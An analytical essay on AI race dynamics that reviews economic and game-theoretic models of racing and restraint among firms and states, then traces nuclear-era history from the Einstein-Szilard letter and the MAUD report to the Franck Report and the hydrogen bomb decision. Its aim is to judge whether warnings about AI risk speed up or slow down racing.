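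Bova and colleagues add a remedy, a pledge by every competitor to give away part of the winnings. If winners must give half the prize to causes that all the competitors value almost as much as their own profits, losing hurts about half as much. In the example with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the winner's safety roughly doubles. Firms gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous. But the winner has to keep the pledge, and Bova and colleagues concede that it might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. The problem is worse among states, because they have no courts to enforce the pledge, and a state with a decisive advantage could by definition break its promises without penalty.

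### When a racer should stop

*Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models a race in which stopping is possible. It begins with a conversation at Davos in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked if he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

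In one model, two firms develop a technology at the same speed until each stops for good. A firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. Development also risks a disaster that would permanently wipe out both firms' profits, and the chance of this per unit of time grows as the technology advances. Once both have stopped, the danger ends and they keep earning from what they have already built.

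Fudenberg and Koh's rule for stopping compares two percentages. If a firm's rival has just frozen its technology, and another month of work would raise all the firm's future profits by 3% but bring a 1% chance of losing them all, the firm should continue. It should stop when the monthly chance reaches 3%. They prove that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond this point. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and then want to stop too, so stopping doesn't give away the lead.

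Because the rule uses proportional gains, a larger prize need not prolong the race. Doubling every profit also doubles what a disaster would destroy, so the stopping point stays the same. In one of the paper's examples, firms in a bigger market even stop sooner. In the worked example above, by contrast, a state that held back put only a fixed 50 at risk. So in this model the claim that AI will make everybody rich is fairly harmless, but the claim that the next step decides who rules is more dangerous, because it raises the proportional gain from going one step further.

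In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the firms stop after about 1.0 unit of time if a lead over the rival brings no extra share of the profits. If the leader's share grows at the rate they use for one of their charts, the firms may continue until about 3.5. Doubling the initial hazard brings that limit back to about 1.7, so in this example a warning that doubled the perceived danger would undo most, but not all, of the effect of rivalry.

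All this requires each firm to see the other stop. If the news arrives late, a firm that stops falls behind while its rival keeps working, and the danger continues. When the average delay is too long, there is an equilibrium (a set of plans that neither firm can gain by abandoning alone) in which both race until disaster. With the values in the paper's charts, the longest tolerable average delay is 15 units of time. By the paper's formula, that limit rises to 35 if the hazard doubles and falls below 7 if the gain from each advance rises by half.

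Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's rival might never stop, whatever the danger. If a firm thinks this likely enough, every equilibrium is a race to ruin. With somewhat more trust, racing and stopping together are both equilibria, and with still more trust, endless racing between two rational firms becomes unlikely. In the example they chart, where news takes two units of time on average to arrive, ruin is certain only if a firm gives its rival less than about a 9% chance of being rational. That threshold is encouragingly low, but the example assumes a technology so dangerous that continuing is nearly always a mistake.

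In this model, telling Washington that China will build superintelligence no matter what anyone does can do more harm than exaggerating AI's power. Such a warning lowers trust, and once trust falls low enough, every equilibrium involves racing.

Learning sooner whether a rival has stopped doesn't always help either. When trust is moderate, two firms may be willing to stop together on an agreed day. But if each can soon find out whether the other has stopped, each prefers to keep going and check first, so neither stops. In one worked example, the agreement holds when this news takes 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, but fails if the delay is shortened to anything above about 0.6. Below that, a firm can risk stopping first and expect its rival to follow.

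Fudenberg and Koh suggest in a footnote that their model may also fit nations, such as the United States and China. But a state would lose its people in a disaster, whereas a firm loses only its profits, so a rational government ought to stop sooner than a rational company with the same information. The model also treats stopping as permanent, while a president can reverse a predecessor's halt. They expect that if firms could restart, the threat of restarting might support an early halt or prolong the race.

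In another version of the model, the danger remains after everyone has stopped racing, as it might if powerful AI systems were already in use. Firms then hold back according to how fast the danger is growing. A severe but steady danger doesn't stop anyone, and a higher level of danger prolongs the race, because firms have less of a future to protect. A warning that we already live under a terrible threat could also make a government race for longer.

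### How much faster a race goes

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a race between three AI companies and gives dates for it. The race runs from the first AI that can automate the engineering of machine learning to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Faster research leaves less time to learn how to make the models safe.

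In one model, three companies racing each other spend half their computing power on research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a rule set the same research share for all three to maximize their joint value, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%.

Gan explains the gap by calculating how much an extra month of delay would have to reduce the danger before a company accepted it. Under the common rule, a cut of 0.25% is enough to make up for waiting longer to be paid. A racing company requires 8.3%. Of this, 0.25 points again make up for waiting, 0.5 arise because the company ignores the harm its speed does to the others, and the remaining 7.5 arise because arriving early improves its odds of winning the market. When Gan makes a head start half as decisive, the companies slow to 29 months and the risk drops to 49%. When a head start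 is twice as decisive, they put every chip they can into research and the risk is 81%.

These numbers are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research. The calculation therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to produce such a race, not whether it is that strong. When he assumes a 25% risk for the racing companies, the common rule reduces it to 3.8%, and the contest explains less than half of the gap on average.

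Gan also finds that one company slowing down alone reduces the risk, but much less than a common rule would. If one of the three slows to the pace the rule would set, the other two cut their research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve. By the same reasoning, he expects the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed, not to slow the race.

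Gan's model also weakens a defence of the warnings by one respondent to Landau-Taylor, who expected a worried government to speed up safety work more than the race. In the model, companies that become safer use some of that safety to go faster. If every company had to put 25% of its computing power into safety instead of 5%, the racers would raise their research from 50% to 75%, and the risk would fall only to 54%. The extra safety is still worth having, but a common rule with the same safety share would reduce the risk to 4%.

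Nobody can impose the common rule on states. The American government could impose one on American companies, but it will be reluctant to if it believes that a Chinese programme will use the time to advance. Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), models this case with two countries. Both benefit from mutual restraint, but a country that restrains itself alone is exposed to the other's progress. An agreement lasts only while each country would have time to respond to a secret advance by the other. As that time shrinks, deterring a secret advance takes more monitoring, until the cost exceeds what the two are willing to pay.

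The most important belief in this companion model is how long a lead must be to be decisive. Two equally capable countries can keep an agreement only if a cheat would need a lead at least as long as the other country takes to respond. Anyone who tells governments that a lead of a few weeks would be decisive therefore implies that no agreement can work, whether or not they intend to. If a decisive lead takes years, the two countries have plenty of time to catch a cheat.

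### Does belief in decisive power favour restraint?

Some writers accept the strongest form of the claim about AI's power and argue that it is a reason not to race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses the name "AGI Racing" for the view they oppose, that national self-interest should lead a state to speed up its own AI development and slow down its competitors'.

Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* assumes, as the racers do, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about survival. If so, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and would have reason to attack it before it was finished, perhaps through cyberattacks or limited strikes on data centres. America could avoid this if China didn't grasp what was at stake, but the paper assumes that it does. America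 could keep the project secret, but something so large would be hard to hide. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be close and an American victory uncertain.

Katzke and Futerman add that only a sudden leap could give a decisive advantage, since rivals could match or interfere with gradual progress. They argue that a sudden leap is also when people are most likely to lose control of the system, and that even if people kept control, whoever ran it would hold a power over their own country that no constitution could check. They conclude that states would prefer mutual restraint to a race and will race only if they expect others to. They call this situation, which is the middle column of the worked example, a trust dilemma.

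The argument is strong against someone who accepts all its premises, but perhaps few leaders do. Some rulers want dominance more than safety, and some would welcome unchecked power at home. The danger of war also depends on the rival believing as firmly as the racer does that AI would give decisive power. If only one government took the warning seriously, it could race with less risk of war. By this reasoning, a warning that persuades both governments is safer than one that persuades only one, contrary to the critics' assumption that each new believer makes matters worse.

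*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) builds a numerical model of a similar argument. Two states each choose either to race for superintelligence, with a 15% chance of catastrophe, or to pause. Their best choices depend on the gap between them, how much the winner gains at the loser's expense, how uncertain the technology is, and the cost of losing control. The model allows the cost of a catastrophe to exceed the whole value of winning, as the cost of extinction presumably would, whereas most models count a catastrophe as no worse than losing everything at stake.

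Formal modelling of a race between two states to build superintelligence yields four kinds of situation. If both states fear catastrophe enough, both pause. If neither does, both race, which happens most easily when they are nearly level. In between, each may be willing to pause only if it trusts the other to pause too, or the leader may pause while the laggard tries to overtake. Pausing is rational in more cases when states doubt that anyone can win, because certainty that superintelligence is feasible makes the leader confident and the laggard desperate. This supports the critics of AI warnings on one point, since a warning that convinces governments that superintelligence is coming soon removes that doubt.

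The paper claims that fear of losing control is growing, which would make a moratorium more likely. As evidence it cites open letters, the CAIS statement and opinion polls, including one from 2023 in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. But the same letters may also have raised the perceived value of winning, which makes a moratorium less likely in the model. Poll respondents also don't decide whether a country races. Two of the seven co-authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, and the paper has not yet been peer-reviewed.

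In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the threat of sabotage would deter any state from trying to dominate the others through AI. They expect rivals to respond to such a bid with anything from covert cyberattacks to bombing data centres. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and say that the great powers are already in something like it. They see it as a source of stability. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman also predict that a rival would attack a superintelligence project, but they see this as a path to war and hope for cooperation instead.

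Arithmetic like that in the worked example (again the author's own) shows when the threat of sabotage would deter a racer. With a prize of 200 and a risk of 30%, a lone racer expects 110. If sabotage would only put it back where it started, with 50, it should still race, because any chance of success is worth having. Sabotage deters only if it leaves the racer worse off than if it had never begun. If it leaves the racer with nothing, it must succeed more than about 55% of the time to deter. A government may also not carry out the threat if it expects the victim to retaliate. Hendrycks and his co-authors mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

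Deterrence would not end competition either. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to build up their own chip industries and adopt AI weapons, and to give up only the bid for total dominance. Saboteurs would have to tell an ordinary advance from the start of such a bid. They could act too late to stop it, or attack another country's industry for nothing.

Rendall and colleagues make a less elegant case that needs fewer premises. They give three dangers of racing: the other side may win, the race may cause a war, and everyone may lose control. A government that finds one of these implausible can still be persuaded by the others. They suggest, for instance, that a state falling behind might hand nuclear launch decisions to AI, and that a country could enter a crisis unaware that hackers had already disabled its forces. They want the United States to improve safety, alone and with others,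 and to avoid provoking a race with China that they think has not properly begun.

But if China did start to race, a government could reasonably conclude from the danger of being overtaken that it should go faster. The case for restraint is therefore strongest before anyone is sure that a race is on. Leonard Dung co-wrote this paper as well as *Against racing to AGI* and the moratorium paper, so the three papers' agreement is not that of independent groups.

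### What rivals need to see of each other's work

Every argument for mutual restraint depends on each side seeing some of the other's work. So does deterrence by sabotage, since a state can't sabotage a project it hasn't found. Katzke and Futerman think inspection could work because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and would not be part of the economy. This now seems doubtful. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes several "AI Manhattan Projects" that big corporations already finance, and companies such as Google and OpenAI build their most advanced systems in the same business that sells chatbots. Rendall and his co-authors cite the difficulty of counting AI as a reason to fear a race, but it also makes their preferred remedy harder.

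What rivals know about each other also matters. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2016 model, competitors become more reckless when they learn how close the race is, while the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model mostly need to know whether the other has stopped. The results are compatible, because knowing a rival's position has a different effect from knowing whether it keeps its promises. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that America and China share the locations of their big data centres and regular updates on what their AI can do. The locations would help each country check that the other had stopped. The updates would show how far each had got, which can be dangerous in the 2016 model if the race turns out to be close.

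Even a complete list of data centres would leave out research, which can make AI more capable without more computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how inspectors could check a ban on such work. It would help somewhat that researchers need computing power to test their ideas and that few people can advance the technology. But the paper also predicts that AI will take over much of the research, and inspectors who had been tracking a few hundred scientists would then have to track software.

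## Nuclear archives: warnings that started weapons programmes and warnings that failed to stop them

Governments have faced a similar choice before, and most of their papers on it are now open. In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, did the experiment that showed that uranium atoms split when neutrons strike them. If each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms, it would start a chain reaction that could power an electricity station or, if fast enough, a bomb. Between 1939 and 1942 scientists in four countries told their governments about the bomb and asked them to act. From 1944 onward a few of these scientists, along with others, warned governments against it.

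### Two letters of 1939

On 24 April 1939 the Hamburg chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German War Office that nuclear physics would probably make possible an explosive many orders of magnitude stronger than any in use. They added that the country that used it first would have "an unsurpassable advantage over the others". This implied that a rival might get the weapon first, though they named no country, and they mentioned no danger to Germany from its own weapon. Harteck said after the war that he had gone to the army because it had money for research, so the letter was at least partly a request for funding.

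It reached Kurt Diebner, an adviser on nuclear physics at the army's weapons research office. When war began in September, Diebner took charge of a uranium project. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* recounts that he used the army draft to bring in the country's leading physicists, including Hahn and Werner Heisenberg.

The famous American letter came later and was far milder. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had thought of the chain reaction in 1933, drafted most of it, and Albert Einstein signed it on 2 August 1939. Einstein (1939), in *Einstein-Szilard Letter*, called it "conceivable" but "much less certain" that a chain reaction would lead to powerful bombs. A single bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port, he wrote, but such bombs might be too heavy for aircraft. He only hinted at the danger from Germany, noting that it had stopped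 selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized and that the son of a senior German official worked at an institute that was repeating American experiments. He wrote nothing about danger to the United States from its own bombs.

Einstein suggested that Roosevelt appoint someone to keep in touch with the physicists, secure a supply of uranium ore, and help them find money from private donors, but he did not ask for a weapons programme.

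The economist Alexander Sachs, who had advised Roosevelt, delivered the letter on 11 October, after the outbreak of war delayed him. Roosevelt replied on 19 October that he had set up a committee. Historians at the Department of Energy write that he approved the research because he believed the United States could not risk letting Hitler alone possess such bombs. Since Einstein had barely hinted at a German bomb, Roosevelt must have inferred much of that danger himself, with help from Sachs, who briefed him in person. That fits Sears's view that leaders interpret a warning through a rivalry they already fear.

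The work moved slowly despite Roosevelt's fear. The committee met on 21 October under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. According to SHiPS's *The Committee on Uranium, 1939*, Briggs was close to retirement and felt no urgency, and he arranged $6,000 from a presidential emergency fund to buy graphite for experiments. In early 1940 his committee recommended that the government fund limited research. In its first months, Einstein's letter led only to a small purchase of graphite and some official attention, though people often credit it with starting the Manhattan Project, America's wartime programme to build the bomb.

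### The British calculation and what it changed in Washington

Most physicists in 1939 thought that a bomb would need tons of uranium, if it could work at all. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees from Nazism working in Birmingham, considered a bomb made only of uranium-235, the rare form that makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium. *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* estimated that a runaway chain reaction would need about 600 grams of it, and that a 5-kilogram bomb would explode with the force of several thousand tons of dynamite.

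Frisch and Peierls underestimated the uranium-235 needed for a bomb by a factor of about thirty. They assumed that neutrons split it roughly three times as readily as they do, and because the required mass depends on the cube of that figure, this alone made their estimate 27 times too low. An estimate in kilograms was still much closer to the truth than one in tons. Serious British work on the bomb began from their figure, which made it look easier to build than it was.

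Frisch and Peierls thought harder about consequences than Einstein had. They called the bomb "practically irresistible" as a weapon, and warned that its radioactive dust would spread on the wind and might kill people miles away. They thought Britain probably could not use it without killing large numbers of civilians, which might make it unsuitable for Britain to use. They still recommended building it as fast as possible, because all the theory was in print and Germany could be working on one. No shelter, they argued, would protect many people, so the best reply to a German bomb would be the threat of a similar one, and it would be too late to start once Germany had one.

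So they stated a moral objection but let the danger from a rival override it. They expected the bomb to harm people under it or downwind of it, and they never described a shared danger or suggested that a British bomb might endanger Britain.

Their Birmingham colleague Mark Oliphant passed the memorandum to Sir Henry Tizard, who headed a government committee on the science of air warfare. Tizard asked the physicist George Thomson to assemble experts to examine it. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, Frisch and Peierls could not be members because they were refugees, but Thomson took them on as consultants. The group's code name, MAUD, came from a misunderstood telegram.

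In July 1941, the members of the MAUD Committee (1941) reported that they had begun "with more skepticism than belief". They now thought that a bomb with 25 pounds of uranium-235 would equal 1,800 tons of TNT, that a plant making enough for three bombs a month would cost about £5 million, and that the material for the first could be ready by the end of 1943. They knew that Germany had taken trouble to obtain heavy water, a material useful in nuclear research, and thought that their own line of work would occur to "any capable physicist". They argued that the effort would not be wasted even if the war ended first, because "no nation would care to risk being caught without" such a weapon, an argument that also supports racing in peacetime.

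Churchill approved the project at the end of August. He wrote that he was personally "quite content with the existing explosives" but felt that he must not stand in the way of improvement, so a warning does not seem to have driven his decision.

The report had a much larger effect in Washington. That spring, the physicist Arthur Compton's *Report of the Uranium Committee* had already recommended an intensified six-month effort. But a second review in July disappointed Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research for Roosevelt. Days later Bush received a draft of the British report, which, according to the Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report*, "helped the American bomb effort turn the corner".

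Even then the paper nearly had no effect. Oliphant flew to America in August and later recalled finding that Briggs had put the British documents in his safe without showing them to his committee. Oliphant then visited the leading American physicists himself. Bush briefed Roosevelt on 9 October 1941, and Roosevelt told him to find out whether the United States could build a bomb and what it would cost. That was two months before Pearl Harbor, so America's entry into the war can't explain the decision, though it partly explains how fast the project moved afterwards. In June 1942 Roosevelt approved handing construction to the army, and by the end of the war the project had cost about $2 billion.

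Einstein had told the president that a bomb was conceivable. The MAUD Committee, whose members had a high reputation with Bush and Roosevelt, offered a method, a cost estimate and a completion date before the likely end of the war. Its claim about destructive power was hardly greater than Einstein's, since 1,800 tons of TNT would wreck a port much as he had imagined, but its claim about feasibility was stronger. Bush had been disappointed by the uranium work before he saw the British committee's draft report, so there is good evidence that the report changed a government's decision. There is no comparably good evidence for Einstein's letter. But the report was an engineering assessment, with little alarm in it.

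### Silence, spies and the Soviet decision

Szilard had wanted to keep the subject quiet. He patented the chain reaction in 1934 and offered the patent to the British War Office as a secret, but the War Office saw no reason for secrecy. The Admiralty took it in 1936. In February 1939 he asked Frédéric Joliot in Paris not to publish measurements of the neutrons that fission releases. Joliot published anyway, and his team's figure, which appeared in *Nature* on 22 April, made a chain reaction look likely. Harteck and Groth wrote to the German War Office two days later. The dates suggest that the article prompted their letter, although physicists everywhere were discussing fission by then and someone else might have written the same letter that summer.

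American physicists accepted Szilard's view in 1940, after the war had begun, and their journals stopped printing work on uranium. Szilard also persuaded Enrico Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured impure graphite and concluded that graphite would not work, and German physicists relied on scarce heavy water. Some historians think the German army would have chosen heavy water anyway, because purifying graphite cost too much.

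Georgii Flerov, a young Soviet nuclear physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, noticed that articles on uranium had vanished from foreign journals. He concluded that other countries were building a bomb in secret, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. He also wrote to Sergei Kaftanov, who oversaw science for the wartime government, that the first state to make a nuclear bomb could dictate its terms to the world. This claim about power is as strong as most of those made about AI, and Flerov did not mention danger to the builder, at least in that passage. His inference from the missing articles is also a good example of Bostrom's point that an adversary may take secrecy as a sign of value. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 scholarly works, reports that Katja Grace, in an earlier study, judged Szilard's success limited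 or ambiguous at best.

Maslov tried before Flerov did. In February 1941 he made a last attempt to interest the army in a nuclear programme, after leading Moscow scientists had criticized the idea, but he failed (Maslov, 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*). Leaving letters like his out of the history would make warnings look more effective than they were.

Soviet spies had meanwhile obtained better information than Flerov. The historian David Holloway explains in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018) that the MAUD report reached Moscow through a British agent in October 1941, but nobody acted on it. German troops were approaching the city, and a bomb three years away could not help. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, also suspected a trap because the information seemed too good.

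For months Moscow had the paper that had prompted Washington to act, but did nothing with it. According to *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, a review of Holloway's book in a historical journal, Beria drew Stalin's attention to the British and American plans in early 1942. Flerov's letters followed in the spring, as did news of German work on the bomb. On 28 September 1942 Stalin signed an order, drafted by the physicist Abram Ioffe, to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible.

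Flerov probably deserves little of the credit for the Soviet atomic project. *Участие в атомном проекте СССР* ("Participation in the Soviet Atomic Project"), a history from Ioffe's old institute by Дьяков and Гуревич (2013), describes the fate of his original letters as still unclear, though one did reach Kaftanov. Kaftanov had visited Hahn's laboratory in Berlin during the brief German-Soviet friendship and already knew about fission. According to The New York Review of Books, it is unclear whether the letter to Stalin would have made a difference by itself. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* ("Russian Physicist Georgy Flerov Was Born in 1913") attributes his recall from the front to intelligence that had confirmed the Western work. Most likely, his letters helped people who were already half persuaded, and spies gave those people evidence to show Stalin.

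The order produced little. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge, saw the stolen MAUD report in late 1942 and told the government that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had believed. Two years later he complained to Beria that the state of the work "remains completely unsatisfactory". As late as May 1945 the two men were asking for only about 400 more people.

After the Americans destroyed Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee under Beria on 20 August 1945 and put enormous pressure on the new industry for quick results, according to Physics Today. Holloway reports that by 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on the project, in a country that had lost 26 or 27 million in the war. Spies shortened the work, and the first Soviet bomb, which exploded in August 1949, copied an American design. Letters and stolen reports had not persuaded Stalin to make the bomb a priority,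 but he did so once a rival had shown that it worked.

### The German programme

Holloway counts four governments that made a decision about the bomb during the war, and only Germany's chose not to go ahead. Its army had received a clear statement of the bomb's power before any other army, and its project began in the first month of the war. Yet the project probably never employed more than about 1,000 people.

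When Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked Heisenberg in 1942 how much money he needed, Heisenberg named so small a sum that Speer concluded the physicists weren't serious. Historians still argue about why he asked for so little. Thomas Powers thinks Heisenberg knew how to make a bomb and hid it. Others think he had never worked out how much uranium-235 a bomb would take, and Peierls, his former assistant, considered him bad at arithmetic. But ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because a German army report of February 1942 put the amount at 10 to 100 kilograms, which was about right.

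The historian Mark Walker gives a simpler reason. Early in 1942 the German army asked whether nuclear weapons could affect the current war, concluded that they could not, and handed the work to civilian scientists. Britain's MAUD Committee had considered nearly the same question six months earlier and concluded that they could. On Walker's account, German officials accepted that the weapons would be powerful and rejected only the claim that they could be built soon. Harteck and Groth's promise of an unsurpassable advantage mattered little to them because they expected the war to end first.

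Fear of a German bomb started the American programme. According to notes to the Energy Department's history, in Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the German programme had foundered by mid-1942, still in the laboratory, but the Americans learned this only when a wartime intelligence mission followed their armies into Europe. The United States had begun building in earnest that same summer. When the news arrived in late 1944, one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left the Manhattan Project because of it. Everyone else stayed, some to end the war with Japan and some to see whether the bomb would work.

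### Warnings against the bomb, 1944 to 1946

A few people had seen the shared danger long before. *Атомная эра* ("The Atomic Era"), a documentary history from the Russian Academy of Sciences, quotes the mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky asking in 1922 whether people would use atomic energy for good or for self-destruction. That year he also founded an institute in Petrograd whose main task, he said, was to master that energy. He saw no contradiction between the warning and the work, and in 1939 he was pressing the government to look for uranium.

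In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr raised the shared danger of atomic weapons with Churchill and then Roosevelt. He urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before anyone used it, so that the powers could agree on controls before they began to compete. That September the two leaders agreed to keep the bomb secret and to have Bohr watched.

Harry Truman heard about the atomic bomb's promise and its danger at the same time. On 23 April 1945 General Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (Groves, 1945) that if the United States kept its lead in atomic weapons, "its future will be much safer". Two days later Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, took a report by Groves to Truman, who had been president for less than two weeks. Stimson also brought his own memorandum, warning that the bomb might completely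 destroy modern civilization. He believed in both its power and its danger but still favoured finishing the bomb and using it.

In June scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck and including Szilard, wrote the Franck Report. They argued against a surprise attack on Japan and proposed showing the bomb to the world in a desert or on a barren island. They expected other countries to catch up within a few years whatever Washington kept secret, and predicted that a nuclear arms race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration. Franck took the report to Washington, but Stimson's office told him that Stimson was away, and Stimson probably never read it. Four senior physicists, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, advised that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. Because Stimson probably never read the report,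 it shows little about whether such warnings persuade, but its forecast was good, as Stalin signed his order for the Soviet bomb programme two weeks after Hiroshima.

After the war the scientists took their case to the public and openly tried to scare people. They founded a federation to lobby Congress and a journal, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Harold Urey, a chemist who had led the work on separating uranium, began a magazine article in January 1946, "I write this to frighten you." A book of essays, *One World or None*, sold some 100,000 copies that spring. Their main success was at home, where Congress dropped a bill that would have given the army a large say over atomic research and passed one, sponsored by Senator Brien McMahon, that set up a civilian commission. The same law imposed secrecy so strict that it cut Britain, which had helped to build the bomb, off from American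 atomic information.

Their larger aim was international control. In March 1946 a panel under Dean Acheson, of the State Department, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, published a plan that Oppenheimer had largely designed. An international authority would own the world's uranium mines and every dangerous nuclear plant, and nations could do only harmless work. Any country that mined its own uranium would be breaking the rules, so inspectors would not have to guess its intentions. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June. It added punishments that no country could veto, and the United States would keep its bombs until the system was running. The Soviet delegate proposed that everyone destroy their bombs first. In December the plan passed a UN commission by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but went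 no further.

Hatz summarizes two explanations for the Baruch Plan's failure. Zaidi and Dafoe blame Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues stress that Moscow saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. Both may be right, but the timing matters more. Stalin had started his crash programme ten months before Baruch spoke, and Holloway's account gives no reason to think any offer would have made him give it up. Scientists had persuaded part of the American government that the danger was shared, but the Soviet government faced a rival that already had the weapon.

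### The hydrogen bomb

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, years earlier than most American officials had expected. Edward Teller and other physicists immediately pushed for a hydrogen bomb, which would use fusion and could be about a thousand times as powerful. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to pursue it.

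All eight committee members present advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Six of them signed a statement that the weapon might become "a weapon of genocide". Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", and wanted the United States to invite other nations to promise not to build one. The committee also argued that the United States could answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb with its stock of atomic bombs, so falling behind in this one weapon would not be fatal. It was trying to reduce the weapon's perceived value and stress its danger in the same document. Judging by the models, this is the right way to argue for restraint. But the members acknowledged that a determined effort had a better than even chance of success within five years.

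The commissioners agreed with their scientists by three votes to two, but most of the others Truman listened to disagreed. McMahon, whose law had been the scientists' great victory, wrote to him that catastrophe was almost certain if the Russians got the weapon first, while an American lead offered at least a chance of survival. On 31 January 1950 three advisers, including Lilienthal, met Truman for about seven minutes. According to an official's later account, Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, was told they could, and said there was then no choice. He announced his decision to go ahead that day.

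Truman asked about the danger from a rival and feasibility. The danger to everyone seems not to have come up, although Lilienthal tried to raise his doubts. But the committee's warning didn't cause the decision either. Teller and his allies were campaigning before the committee met, and the Soviet test would have given them their case without the warning.

The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, thought the Soviet Union would not have matched American restraint. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen it as a trick or as stupidity. Soviet theorists had been working on a hydrogen bomb since before 1949. The United States tested its first true hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller, partly thermonuclear bomb in 1953 and a true hydrogen device in 1955.

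### Did the scientists' appeal to fear help the arms race?

The cultural historian Paul Boyer made the best-known case that the atomic scientists' warnings helped build support for the arms race, in *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985). He argued that the scientists spread fear, and did so effectively, because they believed nothing else could bring Americans to accept something as radical as international control of atomic energy. When the negotiations failed, the public was still afraid. In Boyer's account, people then directed their fear at the Soviet Union and looked to a large American arsenal for safety, which was the policy the scientists most opposed.

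Critics now make nearly the same argument about AI, and some individuals, including McMahon and Urey, fit it exactly. Urey had wanted to frighten the country, but four days before Truman's announcement he said publicly, with regret, that the United States should build the hydrogen bomb. Both men seem to have kept their sense of danger but attached it to a different threat.

Other historians give different accounts. Jessica Wang's *American Science in an Age of Anxiety* (1999) shows how loyalty investigations and anticommunism weakened the movement, so that by the late 1940s many scientists were keeping quiet. Americans had fresh reasons to fear Moscow, above all the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in 1948 and the blockade of Berlin, and it is hard to believe that they needed the *Bulletin* to alarm them. It is also uncertain how much the campaign had frightened them. A 1946 survey by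 Leonard Cottrell and Sylvia Eberhart found that most people accepted that an atomic attack might come, but few worried about it much. Lawrence Wittner, the historian of the movement against the bomb, goes further and argues that public alarm about nuclear weapons restrained governments over the following decades and contributed to limits such as the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests.

The arsenal's growth also fits poorly with Boyer's thesis. In 1946, when the scientists were most active, the United States had fewer than a dozen bombs. It had about 300 only by 1950, when the movement was weak. Technical trouble at the plutonium reactors held back production in the early years, so the lag isn't proof of restraint. Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb followed a mostly secret argument among perhaps a hundred people, who didn't get their ideas from magazines. Boyer's thesis may well explain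 why the public put up so little resistance afterwards, but it is a much weaker explanation of why officials built the weapons.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The messages that started or helped weapons programmes asked for them. Harteck, Szilard, Frisch, Peierls and Flerov all wanted their governments to act, and the governments that responded had understood them correctly. Einstein's letter is therefore a poor example of a warning that backfired. Its modern counterparts are texts that urge Washington to win, including later calls for an AI Manhattan Project. Warnings like the CAIS statement are closer to the Franck Report or the committee's 1949 advice, which failed to slow weapons development but left no clear sign of having sped it up.

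The critics are partly right, because a leader who fears a rival can read more into a warning than it says. Roosevelt read a German bomb into Einstein's cautious letter, which only hinted at one, and a leader could do the same with a statement about extinction from AI.

War explains less than it first appears to, because governments that see each other as enemies can race in peacetime too. War made the Americans and British hurry, but it also kept the Soviet project small while Germany threatened the country, and it led the German army to set the bomb aside. The Soviet crash programme and the decision on the hydrogen bomb both came in peacetime, and the rivals had recently been allies.

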